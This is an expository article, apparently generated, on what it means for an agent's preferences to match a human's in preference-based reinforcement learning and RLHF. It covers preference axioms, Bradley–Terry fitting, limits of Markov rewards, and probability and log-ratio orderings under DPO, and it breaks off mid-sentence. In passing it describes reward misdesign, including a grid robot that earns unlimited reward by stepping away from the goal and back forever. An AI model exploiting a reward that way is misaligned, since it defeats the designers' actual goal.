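# What it means for an AI agent's preferences to match a human's in preference-based reinforcement learning

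## Preferences, rewards and learning from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent using a person's judgements about which of two pieces of its behaviour is better. An agent is a program that chooses actions, such as the software that drives a car or a language model that writes a reply. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, a formula that scores every step, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect a high total. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses human comparisons instead of a written formula because, for many tasks, nobody knows how to write a good one.

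Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. The later name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) at first meant the same thing, but many researchers now use it for training on corrections, numerical scores or written comments as well as comparisons.

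The aim is an agent whose preferences match the human's, but it is unclear how to check this for a particular agent. Doing so requires some vocabulary from preference theory and reinforcement learning, and an example small enough to work through by hand.

### Three car journeys and how to rank them

The example comes from the work of Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. A car can drive safely to its destination (success), stay parked (idle), or drive well until it crashes halfway (crash). *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) used these three outcomes to test reward functions that engineers had written by hand. Knox and his colleagues assumed that any sensible group of stakeholders would prefer leaving the car parked to sending it into a certain collision. They could calculate total rewards for nine published reward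 functions, and seven of them gave the crash a higher total than staying parked.

It is easy to write a reward function that mistakenly scores crashing a car above leaving it parked. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives a toy example in which the car receives +1 for each of four steps of progress and −1 for the crash. The drive that ends in a crash totals +3, while the parked car totals 0.

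The person in the example ranks success first, idle second and crash last. This ranking can be described precisely using weak preference, written *a* ≽ *b*, which means that option *a* is at least as good as option *b*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) derives strict preference and indifference from this relation. A person strictly prefers *a* to *b*, written *a* ≻ *b*, when *a* ≽ *b* holds and *b* ≽ *a* does not. She is indifferent between them, written *a* ~ *b*, when both hold.

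A preference ordering is complete if, for every two options *a* and *b*, *a* ≽ *b* or *b* ≽ *a* (or both). It is transitive if *a* ≽ *c* whenever *a* ≽ *b* and *b* ≽ *c*. An ordering with both properties is called a total preorder, which means that all the options can be ranked from best to worst, with ties allowed.

Suppose a person's preferences are success ≻ idle ≻ crash, which is a total preorder. Her preference for success over crash follows by transitivity, so nobody needs to ask her to compare them. If she picked the crash over the successful drive, her preferences would be cyclic, and no ranking from best to worst could represent them. If she had no view on idle against crash, the ordering would be incomplete, which is different from thinking the two equally good.

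Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, call two options indifferent whenever the person strictly prefers neither, so their definition does not distinguish a tie from a pair that the person cannot compare.

### Rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process. In an example from Knox's lecture, a robot has to reach a goal cell in a grid. The states are the cells, and the actions are moves up, down, left and right. A transition function gives the probability of each next state. If the floor is slippery, a move to the right might work nine times in ten and otherwise leave the robot where it was. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each step, in this case −1 for every move. The process also includes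 a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "in every cell, move right with probability 0.8 and up with probability 0.2". A trajectory is one full sequence of states and actions, such as first cell, right, second cell, right, third cell, right, goal. A stretch of it, say the middle move alone, is a segment. The return of a trajectory τ is the sum of its rewards, each one shrunk by γ for every step that has passed:

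$$G(\tau) = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Three moves with a reward of −1 each give a return of −3 without discounting (γ = 1). With γ = 0.9, they give −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71.

Because of chance, a policy can produce many different trajectories. Its expected return is the average of their returns, weighted by probability. On the slippery floor, an agent that starts one cell to the left of the goal and follows the policy "always move right" needs 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 moves on average, so the policy's expected return without discounting is about −1.11. Training searches for a policy with the highest possible expected return.

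With a reward of −1 per move, the return is the negative of the time taken to reach the goal, so the best policy is the quickest one. Knox's lecture compares this with a reward that seems equally sensible, which gives +1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. Under that reward, with no discounting, a robot can collect unlimited reward by stepping away from the goal and back forever, without ever reaching it.

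Every reward function ranks trajectories, with one at least as good as another exactly when its return is at least as high. This ranking is called the reward-induced ordering. When returns are finite, it is always a total preorder, because real numbers are totally ordered. For the car, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward function under which success returns 10, idle 0 and crash −50. This gives success ≻ idle ≻ crash, which matches the person's ranking. The person supplied only that order, and returns of 3, 2 and 1 would reproduce it just as well.

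### The training loop

In the preference-based setting, the agent still faces states, actions and transitions, but it receives no reward. Wirth and colleagues replace the reward with the probability that a person will prefer the first of two trajectories to the second. They use a probability because people make mistakes. The agent does not know this probability and sees only a sample of the person's answers.

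Later papers often cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) as the founding work of RLHF, and its loop is still the basic pattern. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program cuts video clips of one or two seconds from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person in pairs. She can answer that one is better, that they are equally good, or that she cannot compare them. The program assigns all the weight to the clip she prefers, or splits it equally for a tie. It discards the "cannot compare" answers, so the data don't record which pairs she was unable to rank.

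Next the program fits a reward function, in the form of a neural network, so that the clips she chose tend to get the higher totals. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to collect more of this fitted reward. The changed policy behaves differently, the person sees clips of the new behaviour, and round it goes. (In practice the acting, the asking and the fitting all run at once and pass their results along.)

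To choose which pairs to show the human, Christiano and colleagues fit several reward networks on different random samples of her answers, then pick the pairs on which the networks' predictions vary most. They call this a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it made the results worse. Newer methods still use uncertainty. *UBP2* (2026), for example, uses it to direct the agent's exploration.

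Human time is the scarce resource. Raters in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds to compare an average pair and worked for between half an hour and five hours per experiment. They judged less than 1% of what the agent did, so the fitted reward function had to score the rest.

Wirth and colleagues distinguish three approaches to learning from a person's answers. A program can fit a policy directly to the answers, fit a preference model that predicts which of two options the person will pick, or fit a utility function that scores each option separately. The reward function that Christiano and colleagues fit is a utility function in this sense. Kaufmann and colleagues report that fitting a reward function has since become the dominant approach, though fitting policies directly has come back for language models.

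### From scores to choices

To fit a reward function to answers, the program needs an assumption about how scores turn into choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(G(\tau_2) - G(\tau_1)\big)}$$

The left side is the probability that the person picks τ₁, and its log-odds equal the difference between the two returns. If τ₁ has a return of 1 and τ₂ has a return of 0, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Equal returns give a probability of 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

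To infer rewards from the person's choices, the program uses the formula to find the reward function that makes those choices most probable. If the person picks τ₁ in 73 of 100 showings, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1.

The model's predictions depend on the sizes of the returns as well as their order. In the car example, the returns are 10, 0 and −50. The gap between success and idle is 10, so the model predicts that the person will choose the successful drive about 22,000 times for each time she chooses the parked car. Dividing every return by ten leaves the ranking unchanged but reduces the predicted odds to 2.7 to 1. The scale of the returns therefore sets the predicted rate at which she chooses the worse option, which her ranking alone doesn't specify. Christiano and colleagues also found it useful to assume that she answers at random one time in ten, so no predicted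 probability can exceed 95%, however wide the gap. Whether real answers fit these assumptions is a separate question from whether an agent's preferences match the person's.

The program fits the reward function to predict comparisons and then uses it to train an agent. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, a function that predicts comparisons well can still produce a poor policy.

### How the goal is usually stated

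The literature specifies the loop precisely but is surprisingly vague about its purpose. Wirth and colleagues want a policy that is "most consistent with the preferences of the expert", which they then formalize as a condition that the policy should make the preferred trajectory of a pair the more probable one. Christiano and colleagues say "informally" that the agent should produce trajectories that the human prefers. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes RLHF as a framework "designed to align policy behavior with human preferences". *SPLC* (2026), on robots that move through crowds, describes agents that "act in accordance with human preferences", but it generates its preference labels automatically from a set of evaluation criteria, so it is unclear whose preferences the robot ends up matching.

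According to Christiano and colleagues, if a known reward function generates the human's preferences, the agent should earn a high total reward under that function, which can be measured. But their method is meant for tasks where no such function is available, and there, they say, the only option is for a human to watch the agent and judge how well it does. Researchers also "(tacitly)" assume, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, that the fitted reward function has the same best policy as the true one, which presupposes that a true one exists.

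Knox defines alignment more exactly than most. In his lecture, a reward function creates an ordering over trajectories and over probability distributions on them, and it is perfectly aligned when its ordering over outcome distributions matches the human stakeholder's. He says, "We assume humans also have such an ordering." Muslimani and colleagues likewise assume that the human's answers are transitive. These are reasonable working assumptions, and a good deal of mathematics depends on them, but they leave the human's side of the comparison undefined.

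The looseness matters because whether an agent's preferences match a person's can depend on which meaning of "match" is used. Suppose a fitted reward function returns 10 for success, −50 for idle and 0 for crash. It ranks success highest, as the person does, so an agent that can always complete the drive will do what she wants. But unlike the person, it ranks crashing above staying idle. The reward function therefore matches her preferences if matching means having the same best option, but not if it means having the same ordering.

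A definition has to fix four things before it can give a verdict at all:

1. What is ranked. A preference relation needs a specified set of things to range over. For the car these could be single journeys, gambles such as a 90% chance of success with a 10% chance of a crash, or whole policies.
2. The agent's ordering. One candidate is the ranking that its reward function induces. Another is the ranking one can read off its behaviour, from what it is more and less likely to do. An agent whose policy came directly from the answers has no separate reward function to consult.
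3. The human's ordering. This might be the answers she gave at the screen, or the judgement that those answers imperfectly report, or what she would think after reflection. It may or may not be a total preorder.
4. The matching condition. The two orderings might have to agree on every pair, or only on the best option, or on most of the pairs that anyone has checked.

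## What is being ranked: trajectories, gambles or policies

Returns of 10 for success, 0 for idle and −50 for crash put the three car journeys in the person's order. Now suppose the road is icy, so that a car that sets off has a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing. The expected return of setting off is

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4$$

Staying parked returns 0, so an agent that maximizes this reward sets off. The person may well prefer staying parked to a one-in-ten chance of a wreck. If so, she and the agent disagree about the icy road, even though they agree about every journey whose outcome is certain.

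A lower crash return fixes this. With a crash return of *c*, setting off has an expected return of 9 + 0.1*c*, which is negative when *c* is below −90. If *c* is −100, the expected return is −1, and the car stays parked. But *c* can also be too low. If the person would accept a 1% chance of a crash, then 9.9 + 0.01*c* must be positive, so *c* must be above −990. These two answers about gambles place *c* between −990 and −90, whereas her ranking of the three journeys only required it to be negative.

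A gamble is a probability distribution over trajectories. When chance affects the outcome, an agent that picks a policy is picking a gamble. In the training loop, however, the person compares only trajectories that have already happened. Suppose she picks success over idle 73% of the time and idle over crash 99.3% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model turns those rates into gaps of about 1 and 5, so the fitted returns are 1 for success, 0 for idle and −5 for a crash. Setting off on the icy road then has an expected return of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, which is higher than the return from idling, so the agent sets off. Its decision to take the risk depends on how consistently the person ranked certain outcomes, even though she was never asked about risk.

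### Expected utility and its axioms

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when one set of numbers, attached to trajectories, can reproduce all of a person's choices between gambles. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) states von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for the histories of a learning agent. The theorem uses four axioms, in which *A*, *B* and *C* are any gambles, and *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* is the gamble that yields *A* with probability *p* and *C* otherwise.

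- Completeness and transitivity: as for the three journeys, but now over all gambles.
- Independence: for every *p* strictly between 0 and 1, *A* ≽ *B* if and only if *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* ≽ *pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*.
- Continuity: if *A* ≽ *B* ≽ *C*, there is a probability *p* at which *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* ~ *B*.

A ranking of gambles satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function *u* on trajectories such that

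$$A \succeq B \iff \mathbb{E}_A[u(\tau)] \ge \mathbb{E}_B[u(\tau)]$$

This function is unique except that one can multiply it by a positive number and add a constant. An agent whose return equals *u* agrees with the person about every gamble.

In the car example, we can rescale utilities so that *u*(success) = 10 and *u*(idle) = 0. By continuity, some chance of success makes the person indifferent between setting off and staying parked. Suppose she says it is 95%. Then 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × *u*(crash) = 0, so *u*(crash) = −190. Together with her ranking of the journeys, that one answer determines her choice between any two gambles over the three outcomes.

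Critics have disputed three of the axioms. Completeness rules out pairs that a person can't compare, and Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on virtues such as justice and mercy as a possible example. In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann developed a version of the theory without this axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can only encode goals that involve no incomparable options and no incommensurable values (values that share no common scale). Transitivity is less controversial as a standard for goals, although real people sometimes violate both axioms. Bowling and colleagues don't count this psychological evidence against their account, because they distinguish a person's goals from how she behaves in pursuing them.

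Continuity fails for someone who would not accept any chance of a crash, however small, in order to arrive. No finite return for a crash can represent her preference. With a return of −1,000,000, the agent still sets off whenever the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 100,000. Her preference seems odd on reflection, since anyone who travels by car accepts some risk of a crash in order to arrive. But people do say that safety comes before everything else, which violates continuity if taken literally.

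Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third outcome, in the same proportions, never reverses the preference between them. Bowling and colleagues note that early readers of von Neumann and Morgenstern found this implausible, and they defend it with a persuasive example. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. However, a person can violate independence if she wants the highest chance of arriving, subject to a 5% cap on the chance of a crash. The icy drive has a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of a crash, which is over her cap, so she prefers to leave the car parked. If each option is mixed equally with leaving the car parked, the parked option is unchanged, but the drive now happens only if a fair coin lands heads. The chance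 of a crash falls to 5%, which is within her cap, and the chance of arriving is 45%. She now prefers the coin flip to leaving the car parked for certain, so her preference has reversed.

A person could reasonably want a cap on the risk a car takes. Researchers study goals with limits of this kind as constrained Markov decision processes, and Bowling and colleagues show that these goals can violate continuity as well as independence.

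### Optimal policies without a reward

For the person with the 5% cap, the best policy depends on whether she chooses before or after the coin lands. Before it lands, her best plan is to drive on heads. After it has landed heads, driving carries a 10% chance of a crash, so the best she can do within the cap is to drive with probability one half.

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) study this problem in general in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*. They call a policy optimal if no other policy gives a better gamble from any history that can arise. They prove that a total preorder over gambles does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. In their counterexample, as in the car's case, the best plan from the start includes an action that is no longer best when the time comes to take it.

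Colaço Carr and colleagues call a ranking consistent if, whenever *B* is at least as good as *A*, mixing both with the same *C* leaves *B*'s mixture at least as good as *A*'s. This is one half of independence, since mixing can turn a strict preference into a tie but can't reverse it. If the ranking is a consistent total preorder and the task has a fixed number of steps, an optimal policy exists. One can find it using only the ranking, without numerical values, by working backwards from the last step and choosing at each history an action that leads to the best available gamble.

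An agent could therefore serve some people perfectly even though no reward function represents their ranking, not even one that looks at the entire history. Colaço Carr and colleagues give two examples, which carry over to the car. In one, the person ranks every gamble with some chance of a crash below every gamble with none. Among the risky gambles, she cares only about the chance of a crash. If that chance is 50% either way, she is indifferent between the car arriving and staying parked the rest of the time. In the other, she also ranks gambles by the chance of a crash but breaks ties by the chance of arriving, so she still wants the car to arrive when it can do so at no extra risk. Both rankings are consistent but violate continuity.

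A reward function can still reproduce the tie-breaking ranking exactly on any finite list of gambles, because a large enough penalty for crashing outweighs any difference in the chance of arriving. This fails only when the gambles include arbitrarily small differences in crash risk. A large penalty isn't enough for the rule that treats all equally risky gambles as ties, because the agent would still prefer arriving to staying parked when the risk is the same.

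### From gambles to policies

Bowling and colleagues assume that a person ranks policies by the distribution over histories that each policy produces. (For tasks without a fixed end, they require that her preference between two policies eventually settles as the histories get longer.) Under this assumption, an agent that agrees with her about all gambles also agrees about all policies in every environment.

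The reverse does not hold. On dry roads with a 1% chance of a crash, setting off has an expected return of 9.4 under the reward function with a crash return of −50. The car sets off, as the person wants, and no comparison of policies on those roads would reveal the disagreement about ice. Agreement about policies is always relative to an environment. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves a stronger result: for some tasks, each of several environments has a reward function that captures the task, but no single reward function captures it in all of them.

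People can also prefer one policy to another when both produce the same gamble over trajectories. Suppose two policies drive identically on a closed test track, but only one would brake for a pedestrian. No pedestrian ever enters the track, so both policies produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities. A person would surely still prefer the policy that would brake. Abel and colleagues give an abstract example in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so no reward function can rank one above the other. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption. That seems right for the track alone, because the person cares about roads with pedestrians, where the two policies produce different gambles.

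### What rewards on single steps can express

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assigns a utility to each whole trajectory. These utilities are easy to convert into rewards if a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, because each step can then earn the change in utility it causes. But the program has to store the entire history. Reinforcement learning normally uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step and can represent fewer preferences.

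Abel and colleagues ask which tasks a Markov reward can express, imagining a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and a learner, Bob, who maximizes whatever reward she writes down. They object to defining a task by its best policy alone. In a grid with a goal and a fire, "reach the goal as fast as possible" leaves open whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still, which is the same gap as between crash and idle. They therefore consider three kinds of task:

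- A set of acceptable policies. The reward function must give every acceptable policy the same, highest expected return from the start, and every other policy less. A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ, as long as each beats every unacceptable one.
- An ordering of policies, possibly partial. Expected returns must reproduce it.
- An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, also possibly partial. Returns must reproduce it.

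For each kind, they prove that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward function works. For example, suppose a car drives round a private track with two stretches, which it visits in turn whatever it does, and can keep left or right on each. The person doesn't mind which side it uses but wants the same side on both, so of the four deterministic policies, LL and RR are acceptable, and LR and RL are not.

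Let *r*(1, *x*) be the reward for taking side *x* on the first stretch and *r*(2, *y*) the reward for side *y* on the second. Because the car alternates between the stretches regardless of its choices, the discounted number of visits to each is fixed:

$$V(xy) = w_1\, r(1,x) + w_2\, r(2,y), \qquad w_1 = 1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\dots, \quad w_2 = \gamma+\gamma^3+\gamma^5+\dots$$

Adding up the values of the acceptable policies, and then those of the unacceptable ones, gives the same four terms in each case:

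$$V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL)$$

If LL and RR each had a higher value than both LR and RL, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. So no choice of rewards and discount factor can rank both LL and RR above both LR and RL. Abel and colleagues use the reverse case, in which a person wants a different action in each state, and they mention a natural related example, "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

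The equation also shows the difference between the strict and loose versions of an acceptable set. Suppose only RR is unacceptable. If the other three policies have equal values, RR must have that value too, so no reward satisfies the strict version. A reward of 1 for left and 0 for right on both stretches satisfies the loose version, because over a single undiscounted lap LL earns 2, LR and RL earn 1 each, and RR earns 0.

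Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues devised an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, using 200 sets for each estimate. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are not human preferences, so we can't infer from these results how often no reward function could express a real person's wishes.

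*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a Markov reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal if that policy depends only on the current state. The reward gives +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. On the track, such a reward produces a car that always keeps left, which the person accepts, but it ranks her other acceptable policy, RR, last of the four. The impossibility results therefore matter much more to someone who wants the agent's whole ordering to match than to someone who only wants an acceptable car. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives a practical reason to want the whole ordering. Training often fails to reach the best policy, and a reward that ranks the inferior policies correctly is then more likely to guide it well.

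### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues identify exactly what a person's preferences must satisfy, beyond the four axioms, for a Markov reward to represent them. They call the extra condition temporal γ-indifference. Write *t*·*A* for the gamble in which step *t* happens first and *A* follows. In terms of utilities, the condition is that each step *t* has a number γ(*t*) between 0 and 1 such that, for all *A* and *B*,

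$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big(u(A) - u(B)\big)$$

Putting a step in front of two gambles may shrink the gap between them, but it has to shrink every gap by the same factor, and it can never reverse one. The axiom itself mentions only preferences, so Bowling and colleagues rearrange the equation into an indifference between two mixtures:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

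Let *t* be a wait at a red light. One gamble gives a 50% chance of waiting and then arriving, and a 50% chance of crashing at once. The other gives a 50% chance of waiting and then crashing, and a 50% chance of arriving at once. Both gambles have the same chances of a wait, an arrival and a crash, and a person with γ(*t*) = 1 is indifferent between them. An impatient person prefers the second gamble because the arrival comes early and the crash comes late. A value of γ(*t*) below 1 represents this preference.

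The theorem is that a ranking of gambles satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward function *r* and discounts γ(*t*) such that expected utility represents the ranking, with

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every history *h*, and zero utility for the empty history. The discount can vary from step to step, which is more generous than the single fixed γ of ordinary reinforcement learning. A person whose γ(*t*) really does vary would need an agent with a variable discount as well.

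The person with the two-stretch track violates the fifth axiom. On the second stretch, she prefers to stay on whichever side she kept to on the first. One of the two possible first steps must therefore reverse her preference between the continuations, or create a preference where she had none, and no γ(*t*) from 0 to 1 allows either.

Her preference is coherent, and a Markov reward fails to represent it only because it has no memory. If the car's program also records which side it used last, a reward of 1 for staying on that side represents her ranking. Reward machines work this way, using a small set of memory states to determine which reward function applies. Subramani and colleagues compare reward machines and 16 other ways of stating an objective by the orderings of policies that each can express across all environments. Reward machines, a logic for statements about time, long-run average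 reward and several other methods can each express something that the rest of that group cannot. They conclude that no method is both more expressive than the others and easy to optimize with current techniques.

In preference-based reinforcement learning, the limit applies before the person answers any questions. Subramani and colleagues observe that many methods for learning rewards, including that of Christiano and colleagues, fit a function that scores individual transitions. If the person's ranking depends on earlier events that a transition doesn't record, more comparisons will not make the function match it.

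### Reward as notation

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest treating a reward function as notation. On their account, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and a reward function's meaning is the preference ordering over policies that it induces. Two reward functions with different numbers can therefore mean the same thing, just as "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" are different sentences about the same event. The results on expressivity describe which meanings a given notation can convey.

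This is a useful way to think about matching because it focuses on orderings rather than numbers. It would make little sense to ask whether the car's crash return of −190 equals something in the person's head. But Abel and Ho don't quite settle on what a reward means: they define its meaning as an ordering over policies, yet when they discuss changes to a reward that preserve its meaning, they require only that the best behaviour stay the same.

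## Which ordering belongs to the agent

So far the agent's ordering has been the one that its reward function induces. But a trained agent also has a policy, and the two can rank the same options differently. There are four places from which one could read the agent's ordering:

- The reward ordering ranks trajectories by their return under the training reward, so τ₁ ≽ τ₂ if and only if *G*(τ₁) ≥ *G*(τ₂).
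- The probability ordering ranks them by how likely the policy π is to produce them, so τ₁ ≽ τ₂ if and only if Pr_π(τ₁) ≥ Pr_π(τ₂).
- The log-ratio ordering applies mainly to language models, where the options are responses to a prompt. It ranks each response *y* by log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)), where π₀ is the model before preference training and π is the model after it.
- The choice ordering comes from offering the agent pairs of options, so τ₁ ≽ τ₂ if and only if the agent picks τ₁ at least half the time.

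The reward, probability and log-ratio orderings rank options by a number assigned to each, so they are always total preorders. The choice ordering is complete by definition but can be cyclic.

The reward ordering is the most convenient for theory. It covers every trajectory, including those the agent will never produce, and expected return extends it to gambles. It also doesn't depend on the agent's skill. With returns of 10, 0 and −50, the car's reward ordering ranks idle above crash even on the first day of training, when the car still drives into walls.

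The same independence makes the reward function a doubtful guide to a trained agent's preferences. An engineer can delete the function after training, and the car will drive exactly as before.

### Ranking trajectories by their probability

Wirth and colleagues define agreement through the policy. On their definition, a policy satisfies a preference τ₁ ≻ τ₂ if and only if Pr_π(τ₁) > Pr_π(τ₂), where

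$$\Pr{}_\pi(\tau) = \mu(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\delta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here μ is the distribution over starting states and δ is the transition function. The agent controls only the factors π(*a* | *s*), which causes problems when chance affects the outcome.

Suppose the car's brakes fail on a hill. If it stays on the road, it will crash at the bottom. The only sensible action is to steer into an escape lane, which stops the car safely 10% of the time and wrecks it the other 90%. If the policy steers into the lane with probability *p*, the safe stop has probability 0.1*p* and the wreck in the lane has probability 0.9*p*. The person prefers the safe stop, but no value of *p* makes it more probable than the wreck. At *p* = 0 they tie, since neither can happen. Leaving the chance factors out of the formula doesn't help, because both trajectories then have probability *p* and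 tie again.

The condition also gives odd results when outcomes involve no chance. On a clear road, a car that always completes the drive has a probability of 1 for success and 0 for both idle and crash. Because idle and crash tie, the policy fails to satisfy the person's preference for idle over crash, even though the car does exactly what she wants. To satisfy all three of her preferences, the car would sometimes have to stay parked on a clear road.

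Wirth and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is "typically not sufficient", because the difference between the two probabilities can be infinitesimal. They suggest maximizing the difference Pr_π(τ₁) − Pr_π(τ₂) instead. This works well for the three car journeys. Adding up the differences for success over idle, idle over crash and success over crash gives 2 Pr(success) − 2 Pr(crash), which is largest when the car always completes the drive. But it can fail badly on the hill. If the person has compared only the safe stop with the wreck in the lane, the difference is 0.1*p* − 0.9*p* = −0.8*p*, which is largest at *p* = 0, when the car stays on the road and crashes for certain.

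With several preferences, the result also depends on how much weight each one gets. Wirth and colleagues propose giving the most weight to comparisons among the best trajectories or, if the aim is to prevent major accidents, to comparisons involving dangerous trajectories. The methods they surveyed all used equal weights.

The problem with chance does not arise for language models. A model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the next state is the text so far plus the new token. The probability of a response is therefore the product of its token probabilities, all of which the model determines. *Intuitive Fine-Tuning* (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's preference as these probabilities, and a human's preference as the corresponding probabilities of a human policy. It describes alignment as moving the model's probabilities towards the human's.

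This makes the two sides easy to compare, but it changes what the human side means. How often a person would write something is a poor measure of how highly she ranks it. Most people would rarely write an elegant proof, but many would still prefer to receive one.

### Three responses and a starting model

Developers rarely train a language model to maximize reward alone. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which can already write fluent text. For a single prompt, training then looks for the policy that maximizes

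$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

where β is the weight of the penalty. The solution multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows with the reward, and *Z* rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Take a prompt with three possible responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, which the person prefers in that order. Their rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and β is 1.

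| Response | Reward | Starting probability | Probability after training | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0.01 | 0.035 | 1.26 |
| *b* | 0 | 0.60 | 0.779 | 0.26 |
| *c* | −1 | 0.39 | 0.186 | −0.74 |

The trained model ranks *b* first, *c* second and *a* last by probability, but it ranks *a* first, *b* second and *c* last by log-ratio, as the person does. This is the best possible policy for the objective, so the difference is not a training failure. Training made *a* three and a half times as likely and halved the probability of *c*, but *a* had such a low probability at the start that it is still the least likely response.

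The log-ratios equal the rewards plus a constant of 0.26. For any β, multiplying the log-ratio by β recovers the reward up to a constant, as long as the policy is optimal and the responses answer the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models, relies on this relationship. It uses β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) as the score of each response in the Bradley–Terry model, in place of a separate reward function, and adjusts the policy until the scores predict the person's answers. Researchers call this score the implicit reward.

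For an agent trained with DPO, the implicit reward is the natural replacement for a reward function, but matching a person's ordering on it doesn't ensure that the agent will tend to produce the responses she prefers. In the example, the log-ratio ordering matches the person's perfectly, but the model gives her the worst response about five times as often as the best one.

The log-ratio ordering also depends on the starting model, which is no longer in use. If the same final policy had come from a starting model with probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, the ratios would be about 0.7 for *a*, 0.9 for *b* and 3.7 for *c*, giving the ordering *c*, *b*, *a*. The two trained models would behave identically on this prompt but have opposite log-ratio orderings. The log-ratio describes what training changed, which is useful for studying training, but it is odd to call this the finished agent's preferences.

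The penalty also complicates the reward ordering. A policy that always gives response *a* earns a reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of log 100 ≈ 4.61, for a total of −3.61. The untrained model scores −0.38 and the optimal policy −0.26. So the training objective ranks always giving the best response far below leaving the model untrained, although the reward function ranks *a* first. Anyone who infers the agent's ordering from its training therefore has to say whether that ordering includes the penalty.

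When the penalty is light enough (β below about 0.24), the optimal policy makes *a* the most likely response, and the reward, probability and log-ratio orderings all agree. At β = 0.2, *a* has a probability of about 0.71.

### How often the preferred response was more probable

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested the probability ordering on real models in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the model gives the response human raters preferred at least as high a probability as the other. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the implicit reward is higher for the preferred response. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because users receive samples from the model itself, while the implicit reward depends on the ratio of the model's probabilities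 to the starting model's.

One study sampled 1,000 examples from each of several common preference datasets and scored models including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO. Most of the preference-trained models had a ranking accuracy below 60%.

Response length distorts this measure. If every token had a probability of one half, a ten-token response would have a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and a hundred-token response about 1 in 10³⁰. Raters often prefer longer answers, so a model can appear to disagree with them only because longer texts are less probable. Chen and colleagues therefore also report length-corrected accuracies, though they note that nobody knows how to sample from the corrected probabilities.

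Low accuracy could simply be the effect of the penalty, as it is for the three responses. To check, Chen and colleagues worked out what a perfectly trained model would achieve. If a share α of raters prefers response *w* to response *l*, and their answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the optimal policy satisfies

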